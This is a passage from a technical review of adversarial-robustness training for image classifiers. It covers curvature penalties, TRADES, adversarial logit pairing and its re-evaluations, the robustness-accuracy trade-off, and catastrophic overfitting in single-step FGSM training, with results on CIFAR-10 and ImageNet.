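But LLR is closer to adversarial training than its name implies. Whenever the loss at the perturbed image is above the linear prediction, γ contains ℓ(x + δ), so minimising γ also trains the network to classify that image correctly. On CIFAR-10, Qin and colleagues gave γ a weight of 4 and the clean loss a weight of 2. LLR's success shows that searching for curvature can replace searching for errors, but not that straightening the loss is enough when training doesn't use the perturbed images' labels.

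The more defensible reading of CURE is that robustness at these perturbation budgets needs a loss with a small slope and low curvature, and that adversarial training, CURE and LLR all produce one. In Srinivas and colleagues' tests, the small slope accounts for most of the gain. Low curvature keeps the slope from rising within the perturbation budget.

### Later work on curvature

Two methods penalise slope and curvature together. *SOAR* (2020) uses a quadratic approximation of the loss and penalises an upper bound on the approximation's worst value within the perturbation budget. Tsiligkaridis and Roberts, in *Second Order Optimization for Adversarial Robustness and Interpretability* (2020), search for this worst value step by step. They report that a single step gives more robustness than earlier gradient or curvature penalties, and that more steps give strong robustness in much less time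 than adversarial training.

*Improving Adversarial Robustness of Attribution via Implicit Regularization* (2026) uses a curvature penalty to stabilise attributions, which are estimates of how much each part of an input contributed to a prediction. This is a different goal from robust accuracy, because attributions can change while the prediction stays the same. The explicit penalty worked well but required far more computation than an indirect method based on the learning rate.

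Yu, Su and Zhu (2026), in *Why the Maximum Second Derivative of Activations Matters for Adversarial Robustness*, used AutoAttack but varied the curvature of the activation function within adversarial training instead of adding a penalty. Their adjustable functions range from almost straight to almost as sharp as a rectified linear unit. On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, robust accuracy peaked when the function's largest second derivative was between 4 and 10. At a value of 7, a ResNet-18 reached robust accuracy of up to 54.79% on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, compared with 51.37% for the same network with rectified linear units.

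A peak at intermediate curvature counts against the rule that less curvature is always better, since an almost straight activation function leaves the network too little capacity to learn the task. The preferred range is less certain, because Yu and colleagues trained each setting only once and the largest second derivative doesn't rank the standard activation functions correctly. ELU, with a largest second derivative of 1.0, scored 43.11%, while GELU, at 0.8, scored 51.69%.

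Their explanation also concerns how the loss curves as the network's weights change, rather than as the image changes. They measured this curvature in networks that they had trained without adversarial examples, and found it lowest in the same range of 4 to 10. This is flatness in the "flat minima" sense, so the measurements don't show how the activation function affects the curvature that an attacker encounters.

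## Two losses that tie clean and perturbed predictions: TRADES and logit pairing

CURE and LLR measure how the loss changes around an image. A more direct approach is to penalise the difference between the network's predictions for a clean image and for a perturbed copy. Two losses that do this, TRADES and adversarial logit pairing, appeared within a year of each other. TRADES became a standard baseline, but adversarial logit pairing lost nearly all of its apparent ImageNet robustness when it was re-tested a few months after publication. Their formulas are so similar that this difference is hard to explain.

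### Smoothing predictions without labels

The idea behind both goes back to virtual adversarial training (VAT), which Miyato, Maeda and colleagues (2015), in *Distributional Smoothing with Virtual Adversarial Training*, introduced to improve accuracy on ordinary images. For each image x, the training program looks for the small change r that most alters the predicted probabilities p(x), and adds the size of that alteration to the loss:

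penalty = max_r KL(p(x) ‖ p(x + r)), with ‖r‖₂ ≤ ε

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, Σ_k p_k(x) log[p_k(x) / p_k(x + r)]. It is zero when the two sets of probabilities agree and grows as they become more different. In a two-class problem, if one class's probability falls from 90% to 80%, the divergence is 0.04, and if it falls to 50%, the divergence is 0.37.

The penalty uses the network's own prediction in place of the correct label, which is why the method is called "virtual". It therefore also works on unlabelled images.

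The search for r can't begin with an ordinary gradient step from r = 0, because the divergence is at its minimum there and its gradient is zero. Close to the image, the divergence is about ½ rᵀHr, where H is its Hessian with respect to r, and the worst direction is the eigenvector of H with the largest eigenvalue. VAT approximates this eigenvector by power iteration, which starts from a random direction, multiplies it by H, rescales the result and repeats. More rounds give a better estimate, but a few are enough, as *Uncertainty Sentence Sampling by Virtual Adversarial Perturbation* (2022) notes. In a later paper, *Virtual Adversarial Training* (2017), Miyato and colleagues reported that the computation takes no more than two pairs of forward and backward passes. They achieved the best results at the time on SVHN and CIFAR-10 with only some of the images labelled. According to *Adversarial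 Transformations for Semi-Supervised Learning* (2019), they also compared worst-case changes with random ones to show that the choice of direction matters.

For a two-class network with logit z and probability p, the divergence after a tiny input change r is about ½ p(1 − p)(r·∇z)². VAT with a tiny budget is therefore another squared penalty on the slope of the logit. The penalty weakens as the network grows confident, because the factor p(1 − p) falls from 0.09 at p = 0.9 to 0.001 at p = 0.999. Penalties on the loss gradient have the same weakness. A larger budget reduces the problem, because the divergence becomes large whenever a change within the budget flips the prediction, but this only helps if the search finds that change.

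### How TRADES divides the robust error

Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, started from an exact identity. An attacker can succeed on an image for one of two reasons. Either the network already gets the image wrong, or it gets the image right but the decision boundary lies within ε. Hence

robust error = natural error + boundary error

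The wide network that Mądry and colleagues trained on clean images had a natural error of 4.8% and a boundary error of at least 91.7%. Almost all of its errors under attack came from images that it classified correctly when unperturbed but that lay too close to the decision boundary.

Checking whether an image is near the boundary requires only a comparison between two predictions, one at x and one at x + δ. TRADES therefore trains the network to classify clean images correctly and to predict much the same thing throughout the budget:

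min_θ E [ ℓ(x) + β max_δ KL(p(x) ‖ p(x + δ)) ], with δ inside the budget

Zhang and colleagues write the second term with a general loss and call its weight 1/λ, but the loss is usually the KL divergence and the weight is usually called β. The penalty is the same as the one in VAT, except that TRADES uses a different norm and a more thorough search for the perturbation.

For each batch of CIFAR-10 images, the training program does the following:

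1. It adds Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.001 to every image, because the divergence has no gradient at the image itself.
2. It takes ten steps of size 0.007 along the sign of the divergence's gradient, and projects the result back into a budget of 0.031 (about 8/255) after each one.
3. It computes the cross-entropy loss on the clean images, adds β times the divergence, and updates the weights.

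PGD training uses the correct label as the target at the perturbed image, whereas the second term of TRADES uses the network's own prediction on the clean image. If that prediction is wrong, the second term trains the network to make the same mistake on nearby images, and only the first term pushes it towards the correct label.

Zhang and colleagues justify the loss with a bound for two-class problems. Let f(x) be a score whose sign decides the class. When the predictions at x and x + δ disagree, the product of their scores is zero or negative. If the penalty is a function of that product and is at least 1 whenever the product isn't positive, its worst-case average is at least the boundary error. They also prove that the bound can't be improved for every distribution at once, but it can still be loose on a particular dataset. When they tested it on a network that distinguished handwritten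 1s from 3s, the bound was about 1.2% and the measured robust error was about 0.6%. They call the difference very small, although the bound was about twice the measured error. The bound also assumes a perfect search for the worst-case δ, and they describe the extension to more than two classes as a heuristic.

### What the weight does, and how TRADES scored

Raising β gives the boundary term more weight relative to the clean term. The table shows accuracy in per cent for small networks, with a perturbation budget of 0.1 on MNIST and 0.031 on CIFAR-10.

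| Weight β | MNIST, clean | MNIST, PGD | CIFAR-10, clean | CIFAR-10, PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 99.41 | 91.09 | 91.31 | 26.53 |
| 0.4 | 99.35 | 93.21 | 87.91 | 41.50 |
| 1 | 99.28 | 94.75 | 87.01 | 44.68 |
| 2 | 99.29 | 95.45 | 85.22 | 48.22 |
| 5 | 99.16 | 95.65 | 81.72 | 50.64 |

On CIFAR-10, raising the coefficient from 0.1 to 1 increased robust accuracy by 18 points and reduced clean accuracy by four. Raising it from 1 to 5 increased robust accuracy by another six points and reduced clean accuracy by another five. On MNIST, the loss of clean accuracy was negligible throughout.

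The main CIFAR-10 network, a WideResNet-34-10 trained with β = 6, had 84.92% clean accuracy and 56.61% accuracy under a 20-step PGD attack. Extending the attack to 1,000 steps lowered the latter only to 56.43%. Croce and Hein later measured 53.08% with AutoAttack, a drop of 3.4 points, about the same as for Mądry and colleagues' network. Square Attack, the part of AutoAttack that uses no gradients, found fewer errors than the gradient attacks, so this network shows no sign of gradient masking.

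Based on the AutoAttack figures, Mądry and colleagues' network has a natural error of 12.9% and a boundary error of 43.1%. The TRADES network's natural error is about two points higher, at 15.1%, but its boundary error is about 11 points lower, at 31.8%. Some of that lead may come from the training recipe, because Rice and colleagues' early-stopped network, trained on PGD examples, was slightly ahead of TRADES in both robust accuracy and clean accuracy (85.34%).

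Zhang and colleagues also trained CIFAR-10 classifiers with three competing methods. Stability training, a 2016 method that ties clean predictions to predictions under random Gaussian noise, reached 94.64% accuracy on clean images but only 0.15% under PGD, so tying predictions together gave almost no robustness without a search for the worst perturbation. Combining the ordinary losses on clean and adversarial images gave 45.89% under PGD. Double backpropagation scored 0% under PGD, but its clean accuracy of 95.34% suggests a much weaker penalty than Finlay and Oberman's.

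More evidence comes from the NeurIPS 2018 Adversarial Vision Challenge, where a TRADES entry came first out of about 2,000 submissions. Attackers saw only each model's predicted label, so its gradients could not have misled them. The average ℓ2 change needed to fool the TRADES entry was 11.41% larger than for the runner-up.

### Adversarial logit pairing

Ten months before TRADES, Kannan, Kurakin and Goodfellow (2018), in *Adversarial Logit Pairing*, had proposed a loss with the same general shape. They reasoned that ordinary adversarial training gives an image and its perturbed copy the same label, but contains no information that the two are more alike than any other two images of that class. Adversarial logit pairing (ALP) adds that information:

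J + λ · average of D(z(x), z(x′))

Here J is the cross-entropy loss on a batch that is half clean and half adversarial, x′ is the adversarial version of x, and D is an L2 loss, based on the squared distance between the logits for x and x′.

They also tried two variants that take less computation because they need no attack during training. Clean logit pairing applies the same penalty to random pairs of clean images, usually from different classes. It began as a control experiment, but to their surprise it seemed to make networks robust on MNIST and SVHN. They suspected it worked by keeping the logits small, so they also tested logit squeezing, which penalises the size of the logits directly.

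The main result for logit pairing was on ImageNet, where no defence had yet held up against multi-step attacks. The experiments used a perturbation budget of 16/255, twice the usual CIFAR-10 value, and targeted attacks, which try to make the network predict one chosen wrong class. An attack counted as a failure if the network still predicted the correct class. Training took about six days on 50 machines.

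| Training method | Accuracy under attack (%) |
|---|---|
| Normal | 0.7 |
| Earlier adversarial training, best reported | 1.5 |
| Half clean, half PGD examples | 3.9 |
| The same with adversarial logit pairing | 27.9 |

A sevenfold gain from one added term should invite suspicion, especially since none of the attacks ran for more than ten steps.

### Two re-tests

Engstrom, Ilyas and Athalye (2018), in *Evaluating and Understanding the Robustness of Adversarial Logit Pairing*, attacked the ImageNet model that Kannan and colleagues had released. Raising the PGD steps from the released code's default of 20 to 100 significantly lowered the model's accuracy. With up to 1,000 steps, accuracy fell to 0.6%, and the attack produced the chosen wrong class for 98.6% of images. When the attack aimed for any wrong class instead of a chosen one, accuracy was 0.1%.

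Kannan and colleagues accepted the new result but told Engstrom and colleagues that the published figures, including the 27.9%, came from other, unreleased models. The re-test therefore did not directly measure the network behind the 27.9% claim, but it shows that the method can produce a network with no robustness and that the published attacks were too short to rule this out.

*Logit Pairing Methods Can Fool Gradient-Based Attacks* (Mosbach, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2018) examined a different released model, fine-tuned on Tiny ImageNet, a smaller dataset with 200 classes. The model's accuracy was 31.8% under a ten-step attack, 10.0% under a 400-step attack with larger steps, and 3.6% under the longer attack with 100 random starts.

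They also trained their own networks. The table gives accuracy in per cent under PGD with default settings and under their strongest PGD attack, with budgets of 0.3 on MNIST and 16/255 on the other datasets. The attacks on Tiny ImageNet were targeted.

| Training method | MNIST, default | MNIST, strongest | CIFAR-10, default | CIFAR-10, strongest | Tiny ImageNet, default | Tiny ImageNet, strongest |
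|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean logit pairing | 62.4 | 4.1 | 2.8 | 0.0 | 12.2 | 0.7 |
| Logit squeezing | 70.6 | 5.0 | 27.0 | 1.7 | 12.8 | 0.8 |
| ALP, labels on clean images only | 96.0 | 88.9 | 23.6 | 10.7 | 17.2 | 0.8 |
| Half adversarial | 95.6 | 88.2 | 18.6 | 7.3 | 25.1 | 9.4 |
| Half adversarial with ALP | 97.2 | 89.9 | 21.8 | 10.5 | 26.3 | 13.5 |
| Fully adversarial | 95.2 | 88.0 | 16.0 | 6.7 | 25.5 | 16.3 |
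| Fully adversarial with ALP | 96.6 | 85.7 | 19.0 | 6.4 | 25.4 | 16.5 |

The two variants that need little compute gave almost no real protection. On MNIST and CIFAR-10, ALP kept about as much robustness as adversarial training even when the label loss used only clean images. Adding it to half-adversarial training raised robustness by two to four points, but adding it to fully adversarial training made no consistent difference. Mosbach and colleagues tested 1,000 images per dataset, so gaps of a point or two could be due to chance. They also say that the remaining gains might come from a distorted loss surface that even their strongest attack could not overcome.

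Both groups plotted the loss around individual images. Engstrom and colleagues found that ALP sometimes produced a bumpier surface than normal training, with a small region of low loss immediately around the image that attacks needed more steps to escape. Mosbach and colleagues found many local maxima. They also restarted PGD 10,000 times on single images in the clean-pairing network, and for some images only a few starting points led to an error. In PGD-trained networks, by contrast, the final losses had clustered tightly.

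A penalty meant to smooth the network's output thus made its loss surface rougher, just as adversarial training on a weak attack can.

### Which differences can explain the outcome

Engstrom and colleagues pointed out that ALP departs from Mądry and colleagues' objective by including the loss on clean images. This can't be the decisive difference, because TRADES applies the label loss only to clean images. In Mosbach and colleagues' runs, the proportion of clean images mattered on Tiny ImageNet but not on MNIST or CIFAR-10. On Tiny ImageNet, training only on adversarial images beat training on an even mix of clean and adversarial images by seven points.

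Their other objection was that Kannan and colleagues trained with targeted attacks on ImageNet, which push each image towards a single wrong class, so training never covers the rest of the neighbourhood. The evidence fits this objection better. The version of ALP closest to TRADES, with labels on clean images only, stayed robust on the two datasets where Mosbach and colleagues trained without targeted attacks. On Tiny ImageNet, where the training attack aimed at the least likely class, its accuracy under attack collapsed to 0.8%. They also confirmed that adversarial training on Tiny ImageNet improved when they switched to untargeted attacks. But the datasets differ in more than the attack, so this explanation is only a strong suspicion.

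Zhang and colleagues emphasise two other differences. TRADES searches for the input change that maximises the same divergence it penalises, while ALP searches for a high classification loss and then penalises a distance between logits. The TRADES loss also comes with a theoretical bound. None of these experiments varies the search objective or the distance measure alone, so their separate effects are unknown. If saturation were the problem, ALP should have done better, because when a confident network has steep logits, the distance between logits stays large but the KL divergence does not.

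The bound offers little protection in practice, since TRADES can fail in the same way. Li, Liang and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Overestimation and Instability in TRADES*, trained networks on CIFAR-100 with identical settings but different random seeds. The table compares two of these networks, with accuracy in per cent.

| Run | Clean | PGD, 10 steps | Square Attack | AutoAttack |
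|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regular | 53.63 | 24.41 | 24.26 | 20.27 |
| Unstable | 55.93 | 28.72 | 12.15 | 10.42 |

The unstable network had higher accuracy on clean images and under PGD, but Square Attack showed that it had half the real robustness of the other network. A developer choosing by the clean and PGD figures would have picked the less robust network.

Li and colleagues trained ten networks for each of several settings and counted a run as unstable if its accuracy under PGD exceeded its accuracy under Square Attack by at least eight percentage points. With β = 1, all ten runs were unstable at every batch size and learning rate they tried. With β = 3 and a learning rate of 0.1, ten runs were unstable at a batch size of 128, seven at 256 and none at 512. With β = 6, no setting had more than one unstable run. Instability was also more likely on datasets with more classes.

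These results may also help explain why the two losses fared so differently. Zhang and colleagues' best-known network used a weight of 6 on a dataset with ten classes, the safest conditions in this comparison. ALP's headline result came from a dataset with 1,000 classes. The two methods' weights aren't directly comparable, though, because they multiply different quantities. The results also cast some doubt on the lower-weight rows in Zhang and colleagues' table, which rest on PGD alone, although CIFAR-10 is less prone to the problem than CIFAR-100.

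Li and colleagues suspect that TRADES can become unstable because its penalty, like ALP's, compares two predictions instead of comparing a prediction with a label. In one unstable run, accuracy on the perturbed training images at times exceeded accuracy on the clean ones, so the attack was helping the network. The weight gradient of the divergence term jumped when the instability began, while that of the cross-entropy term stayed steady. Some runs later recovered by themselves. As a remedy, they monitor a linear estimate of how much the loss could still rise from the point where the attack stopped, and add Gaussian noise to the inputs if the estimate passes a threshold.

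### The argument that robustness must cost accuracy

TRADES makes the trade-off between clean and robust accuracy an explicit setting. In *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) constructed a problem in which this trade-off is unavoidable.

Each example has a label y of +1 or −1. One strong feature equals y 95% of the time and −y otherwise. Each of d weak features equals ηy plus random noise with a standard deviation of 1. Suppose d is 10,000 and η is 0.03. A single weak feature barely predicts the label, but the average of all of them has a mean of 0.03y and a standard deviation of 0.01, so its sign matches the label about 99.9% of the time.

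An attacker who can change every feature by 2η, or 0.06, can shift the weak features to look exactly like those of the opposite class. The strong feature is either +1 or −1, so a change of this size barely affects it. A classifier that uses only the strong feature is therefore 95% accurate with or without an attack.

A classifier with 99% clean accuracy can misclassify at most a fifth of the 5% of examples whose strong feature is misleading, because those errors alone would account for its entire 1% error rate. On the rest, it must follow the weak features over the strong one. An attack on an ordinary example creates the same combination of a strong feature and weak features that contradict it, so the classifier follows the weak features there too and gets at most a fifth of the ordinary examples right. Its robust accuracy therefore can't exceed 0.95 × 20%, or 19%. More data wouldn't help,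 because the conflict is in the distribution itself.

Zhang and colleagues give an even simpler example, in which the two classes alternate along a line in intervals of width ε. The most accurate classifier labels every clean input correctly and every attacked input incorrectly, while a classifier that always predicts the same class is wrong half the time on both clean and attacked inputs.

Experiments on real images only partly support the argument. Tsipras and colleagues found that adversarial training could improve clean accuracy when training data were scarce, particularly on MNIST. The benefit disappeared with more data, and adversarial training lowered clean accuracy on full datasets.

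### The argument that it need not

Both constructions depend on classes that overlap or touch. *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues, 2020) tested whether image classes do, by measuring the ℓ∞ distance from each training image to the nearest training image of another class. The smallest such distance on CIFAR-10 was 0.212, or 54 of the 255 brightness levels. Perturbations of up to 8/255 can make two images identical only if the images are within 16 levels of each other. Classes in MNIST, SVHN and a subset of ImageNet were also too far apart to overlap under the perturbations considered, apart from a few duplicated or very noisy images.

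They then proved that if any two inputs from different classes are at least 2r apart, a classifier can have perfect clean and robust accuracy. This classifier scores each class by the distance from the input to the nearest possible member of that class, divided by r, and picks the class with the lowest score. A clean input scores 0 for its own class and at least 2 for every other. A change of size r can move any score by at most 1, so no other class can score lower than the correct one. The scores also change slowly everywhere, with a Lipschitz constant of 1/r.

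The proof shows that such a classifier exists, but building it would require knowing every possible image of every class. Separation in the ℓ∞ norm is also a weak condition, because two unrelated photographs nearly always differ strongly in at least one of 3,072 values. Even a separated problem can be hard to learn robustly. *Sample Complexity of Adversarially Robust Linear Classification on Separated Data* (2020) studies a family of separated distributions for which the number of examples needed for ordinary accuracy doesn't depend on the input dimension, while the number needed for robust accuracy grows in proportion to it.

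Yang and colleagues' own measurements point to the same difficulty. They estimated smoothness by searching around each test image for the largest change in the network's output per unit of ℓ∞ change in the image. The table shows their CIFAR-10 results in per cent under ten-step PGD. Each robust training accuracy is the robust test accuracy plus the reported gap.

| Training method | Clean, training | Clean, test | PGD, training | PGD, test | Output change per unit |
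|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 100.0 | 93.8 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 425.7 |
| Gradient penalty | 94.9 | 80.7 | 25.3 | 21.3 | 28.5 |
| LLR | 100.0 | 91.4 | 26.6 | 22.1 | 94.7 |
| PGD training | 99.8 | 83.5 | 93.5 | 43.5 | 26.2 |
| TRADES, β = 1 | 99.8 | 85.0 | 88.3 | 43.7 | 28.0 |
| TRADES, β = 6 | 98.9 | 84.5 | 91.2 | 48.6 | 13.1 |

PGD training and TRADES come close to achieving both clean and robust accuracy on the training images, and most of the drop in accuracy appears on new images. For these networks, the trade-off is largely a failure to generalise, not a lack of capacity to represent a robust and accurate classifier.

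Yang and colleagues conclude that the more robust methods are also the smoother ones. This is generally true, but the gradient-penalised network is an important exception on CIFAR-10, where it is about as smooth as the network trained on PGD examples but has half the robust accuracy. As with the scaled linear classifier, a network can lower its slope without moving the boundary. The LLR result is weaker evidence about the method, because Qin and colleagues reached far higher robustness with LLR.

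To improve generalisation, Yang and colleagues added dropout, which switches off a random selection of the network's units at each training step. On SVHN, dropout raised the accuracy of TRADES with β = 3 from 91.9% to 94.1% on clean images and from 54.4% to 62.4% under PGD. On CIFAR-10 with β = 6, it raised robust accuracy from 48.6% to 52.3%, but clean accuracy hardly changed and remained nine points below that of normal training. When added to PGD training on CIFAR-10, dropout improved clean accuracy but not robustness.

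Recent work still treats the trade-off between clean and robust accuracy as unsolved. In *Robust Alignment*, Wang, Ye and colleagues (2026) studied training images that a network classifies correctly but misclassifies after an attack with a tenth of the usual budget. Reducing the perturbations on these images during adversarial training barely changed robust accuracy, and a suitably small perturbation improved clean accuracy. Reducing the perturbations on the other images severely damaged robustness. They think full-strength perturbations of images so near the decision boundary complicate it without teaching the network anything useful. Another possibility is that these images are very hard to protect at the full budget, so trying to protect them adds little robustness.

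Wang and colleagues combine smaller perturbations for these images with a new consistency term. The training program makes two altered versions of an image, for instance by cropping or flipping it, and finds an adversarial example for each. It then trains the network so that its prediction for a blend of the two adversarial examples matches the same blend of its predictions for the two unattacked versions. TRADES penalises any change in the prediction, whereas Wang and colleagues want the network's internal signals to change in proportion to the perturbation, as long as the final label stays the same. Their aim is therefore closer to local linearity than to flatness. They report better combinations of clean and robust accuracy than four standard baselines and 14 related methods on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet, though a trade-off between the two remains.

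## Single-step adversarial training and its sudden collapse

Networks that Mądry and colleagues trained on FGSM examples misclassified every input under PGD attack, and for several years researchers dismissed one-step training as ineffective. Later experiments showed that such networks often become robust at first, then lose nearly all of that robustness within a single epoch. The collapse does not show up in the training loss, which is measured only at the FGSM examples and stays low there.

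### What a single step saves

Training with seven-step PGD needs eight forward-backward passes per weight update, and training with FGSM needs two. *Fast is better than free* (Wong, Rice and Kolter, 2020) measured the time saved. It sped up both methods with a short run in which the learning rate rises and then falls, and with 16-bit arithmetic for some of the computation. It also tested "free" adversarial training, a 2019 method by Ali Shafahi and colleagues that repeats each batch several times and uses each backward pass to update both the perturbation and the weights. The table shows how long each method took on one consumer graphics card to reach 45% accuracy on CIFAR-10 against PGD attacks with a budget of 8/255.

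| Training method | Epochs | Minutes |
|---|---|---|
| PGD, original recipe and network | 205 | 4,966 |
| PGD, sped up | 10 | 17.5 |
| "Free" training, sped up | 80 | 17.4 |
| FGSM from a random start, sped up | 15 | 6.3 |

Most of the reduction came from the faster recipe and a different network. The single step itself cut the time by a factor of about 2.8. On ImageNet, FGSM training took 12 hours on four of the same cards to reach 43% accuracy under PGD at 2/255, compared with 52 hours for "free" training.

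With somewhat longer runs on CIFAR-10, FGSM training reached 46.06% accuracy under PGD attack and seven-step PGD training reached 50.69%, although Wong and colleagues describe the two methods as equally effective. They confirmed that the robustness was real on small MNIST networks, using a program that computes robust accuracy exactly. At a perturbation budget of 0.1, 96.8% of test images were provably safe after FGSM training and 96.7% after PGD training.

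### The collapse

FGSM training worked only with certain starting points and step sizes. The next table gives the percentage accuracy of CIFAR-10 networks that Wong and colleagues trained with a perturbation budget of 8/255.

| Where the attack starts | Step size | Clean | PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| The original image | 8/255 | 85.18 | 0.00 |
| The previous batch's perturbation | 8/255 | 86.02 | 42.37 |
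| A random point within the budget | 8/255 | 85.32 | 44.01 |
| A random point within the budget | 10/255 | 83.81 | 46.06 |
| A random point within the budget | 16/255 | 86.05 | 0.00 |

Clean accuracy is similar in every row, so it can't be used to tell which networks failed. Wong and colleagues named the failure catastrophic overfitting. It affects the training images too, so a five-step PGD attack on one training batch after each epoch is enough to detect it. Stopping the run just before the collapse left the network in the first row with 38.86% robust accuracy, but only 71.14% clean accuracy.

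*Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training* (Andriushchenko and Flammarion, 2020) describes one collapse. A ResNet-18 trained normally on FGSM examples until about epoch 23, when its test accuracy under PGD dropped from 40.1% to 0.0% and its accuracy under FGSM jumped from 43.5% to 86.7%. Until then, the average loss under PGD had never exceeded the average loss under FGSM by more than 5%, so a single step had been finding nearly the worst change within the budget.

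The shape of the loss surface explains how accuracy against FGSM and accuracy against PGD can move in opposite directions. In *SORA*, Teymourian, Moslemi and colleagues (2026) attacked a collapsed network with FGSM steps of many lengths. Accuracy fell sharply for steps of 2/255 but was unexpectedly high for steps of 6/255. Along the attack's direction, then, the loss peaks close to the image and falls again before the distance at which the training attack lands. FGSM steps over this peak, while PGD's smaller steps reach it. Wong and colleagues had earlier found that PGD's perturbations mostly lay near the edge of the budget when it attacked a robust network, but more often in the interior when it attacked a collapsed one.

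This is an unusually specific kind of gradient masking, because the gradient at the image is unreliable only for attacks that take too large a step along it. Some FGSM examples even have a lower loss than the original images, which is why accuracy under attack can exceed clean accuracy.

Andriushchenko and Flammarion measured the distortion with what they call gradient alignment, the average cosine similarity between the gradient at an image and the gradient at a random point within the budget. It is 1 if the loss is linear throughout the budget and close to 0 if the gradients point in unrelated directions. In their ResNet-18, it fell from 0.95 to 0.05 within an epoch.

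Collapse doesn't require a deep network. Researchers reproduced it with a single convolutional layer of four filters, small enough to inspect. One filter had become an edge detector that strongly amplifies pixel-level noise. Setting that filter to zero raised gradient alignment from 0.08 to 0.71, its level before the collapse. The researchers could not find responsible filters in the deep network.

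The same measure suggests that FGSM training starts out well because a surface that defeats FGSM develops only during training. An untrained ResNet-18 had an alignment of 0.85, and they proved that alignment cannot be below 0.5 for very wide single-layer networks with random weights.

### Why a random start helps, and where it stops helping

Wong and colleagues suggested that random starts work by making the training examples more varied. FGSM started from the original image changes every pixel value by exactly ε, apart from the few whose gradient is zero, so the network never trains on changes between zero and ε.

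Andriushchenko and Flammarion tested this by training on ten-step PGD examples after pushing every pixel's change out to the full ±ε. These networks also trained without intermediate changes, yet they reached 50.64% accuracy under PGD, compared with 50.48% for ordinary PGD training, so variety in the size of the changes was evidently not decisive.

Their own explanation was that a random start shortens the perturbation. The attack adds uniform noise within the budget, takes a step of size α, and clips the result back into the budget. They proved that the average Euclidean length of the outcome is at most

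√d · √(ε²/3 + α²/2 − α³/(6ε))

for d pixel values. With ε = 8/255 and α = 10/255, this is the length of a perturbation that changes every value by about 7.1/255. In a quadratic approximation, the error of the linear estimate grows with the square of the length, so even a modest reduction makes FGSM more accurate. Plain FGSM with a step of 7/255 and no randomness then did as well as the random start, with 45.35% against 45.60%, whereas a full step of 8/255 gave 36.35%. They stopped all three runs early. *Revisiting and Exploring Efficient Fast Adversarial Training via LAW* (2023) also reports that FGSM training with a small step, such as 4/255, does not collapse.

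If that is all a random start does, it should only delay the collapse to larger budgets. On CIFAR-10, it raised the largest budget at which FGSM training worked from 6/255 to 9/255, and robust accuracy was again zero at 10/255. On ImageNet, however, FGSM training with random starts collapsed to 0.1% robust accuracy at a budget of 6/255, while plain FGSM training kept 20.6%. The ImageNet runs required too much compute to repeat with several random seeds, and Andriushchenko and Flammarion did not resolve the contradiction.

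N-FGSM, which Pau de Jorge and colleagues proposed in 2022, is harder to reconcile with the explanation. It starts from noise of up to twice the budget, takes a step of 8/255 and does not clip the result to the budget. If the noise and the step are roughly independent, the typical change per pixel value is about 12/255, much larger than plain FGSM's 8/255. Yet N-FGSM trains robust CIFAR-10 networks in settings where plain FGSM collapses.

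### GradAlign

A more direct remedy is to keep the gradients aligned. Andriushchenko and Flammarion add a penalty called GradAlign to the loss on FGSM examples:

λ [1 − cos(∇ℓ(x), ∇ℓ(x + η))]

where η is a new random point within the budget for each image, and λ sets the strength. LLR also penalises departures from linearity, but it has to search for the worst one with several gradient steps, whereas GradAlign only needs the gradient at one random point.

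Because the cosine doesn't depend on the gradients' length, a network can't satisfy GradAlign just by scaling its logits until the gradient is tiny, as it can with a plain gradient penalty. GradAlign also can't make a network robust by itself, because a linear two-class classifier satisfies it perfectly however close its boundary is to the data. Training on FGSM examples has to move the boundary away from the data, and the penalty keeps those examples close to the worst-case perturbations.

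The table gives CIFAR-10 accuracy in per cent for a ResNet-18, averaged over five training runs, under a 50-step PGD attack with ten restarts. The attack on each network used the same perturbation budget as its training.

| Training method | Clean, 8/255 | PGD, 8/255 | Clean, 16/255 | PGD, 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 85.16 | 0.02 | 73.76 | 0.00 |
| FGSM, random start | 84.32 | 45.10 | 72.18 | 0.00 |
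| FGSM with GradAlign | 81.00 | 47.58 | 58.46 | 28.88 |
| PGD, 2 steps | 82.15 | 48.43 | 68.65 | 9.92 |
| PGD, 10 steps | 81.88 | 50.04 | 60.28 | 33.24 |

At the usual perturbation size of 8/255, GradAlign was slightly less accurate than two-step PGD on both clean and attacked images, and probably slower to train. Its penalty needs double backpropagation, which made training take about three times as long as FGSM training. Two-step PGD should take only one and a half times as long as FGSM, judging by the number of passes. GradAlign's advantage over FGSM with a random start also shrank from 2.5 points to 1.7 under AutoAttack (44.54% against 42.80%).

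The evidence for GradAlign comes from larger budgets. At 16/255, both other one-step methods collapsed, and two-step PGD varied so much between runs (a standard deviation of 14 points) that some of them must have collapsed too. GradAlign kept 28.88% accuracy under PGD and 20.56% under AutoAttack. Networks trained with it did not collapse at budgets of up to 32/255 or in runs of 200 epochs, though they lost a little robustness in longer runs. Andriushchenko and Flammarion attribute this loss to robust overfitting, a slower decline with separate causes. They chose the penalty's strength by accuracy on the test sets, so the reported figures may be slightly too high.

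### SORA's adaptive steps

Teymourian and colleagues attribute the collapse to perturbations of a fixed and fairly large size. If every training example lies at the same distance from its original image, the network can reduce its loss at that distance without reducing it at smaller ones. They call this epsilon overfitting. This account would explain N-FGSM's success, because large unclipped noise makes the total perturbation vary widely in size and direction.

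The SORA method estimates how far FGSM can step before the loss stops rising. It needs two gradients, both of which ordinary FGSM training already produces. The first is the gradient g that the attack follows. The second is the gradient g′ at the finished adversarial example, which comes from extending the weight update's backward pass to the pixels.

They use the cosine between g and g′, which they call PertAlign, as a warning signal. GradAlign's measure compares the gradient at the image with the gradient at a random point, while PertAlign uses a point along the attack's direction, where the loss usually curves more. In one CIFAR-10 run with plain FGSM training, PertAlign began to fall at batch 3,775, about 50 batches before the accuracies under FGSM and PGD visibly separated. They say PertAlign gives earlier warning than other measures, but GradAlign's measure began to drop at the same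 batch in that run. PertAlign's clearer advantage is that it takes almost no computation.

The step size comes from a quadratic model of the loss. Let p be the sign of g and H the Hessian. A step of size α changes the loss to

ℓ(x + αp) ≈ ℓ(x) + α‖g‖₁ + ½α² pᵀHp

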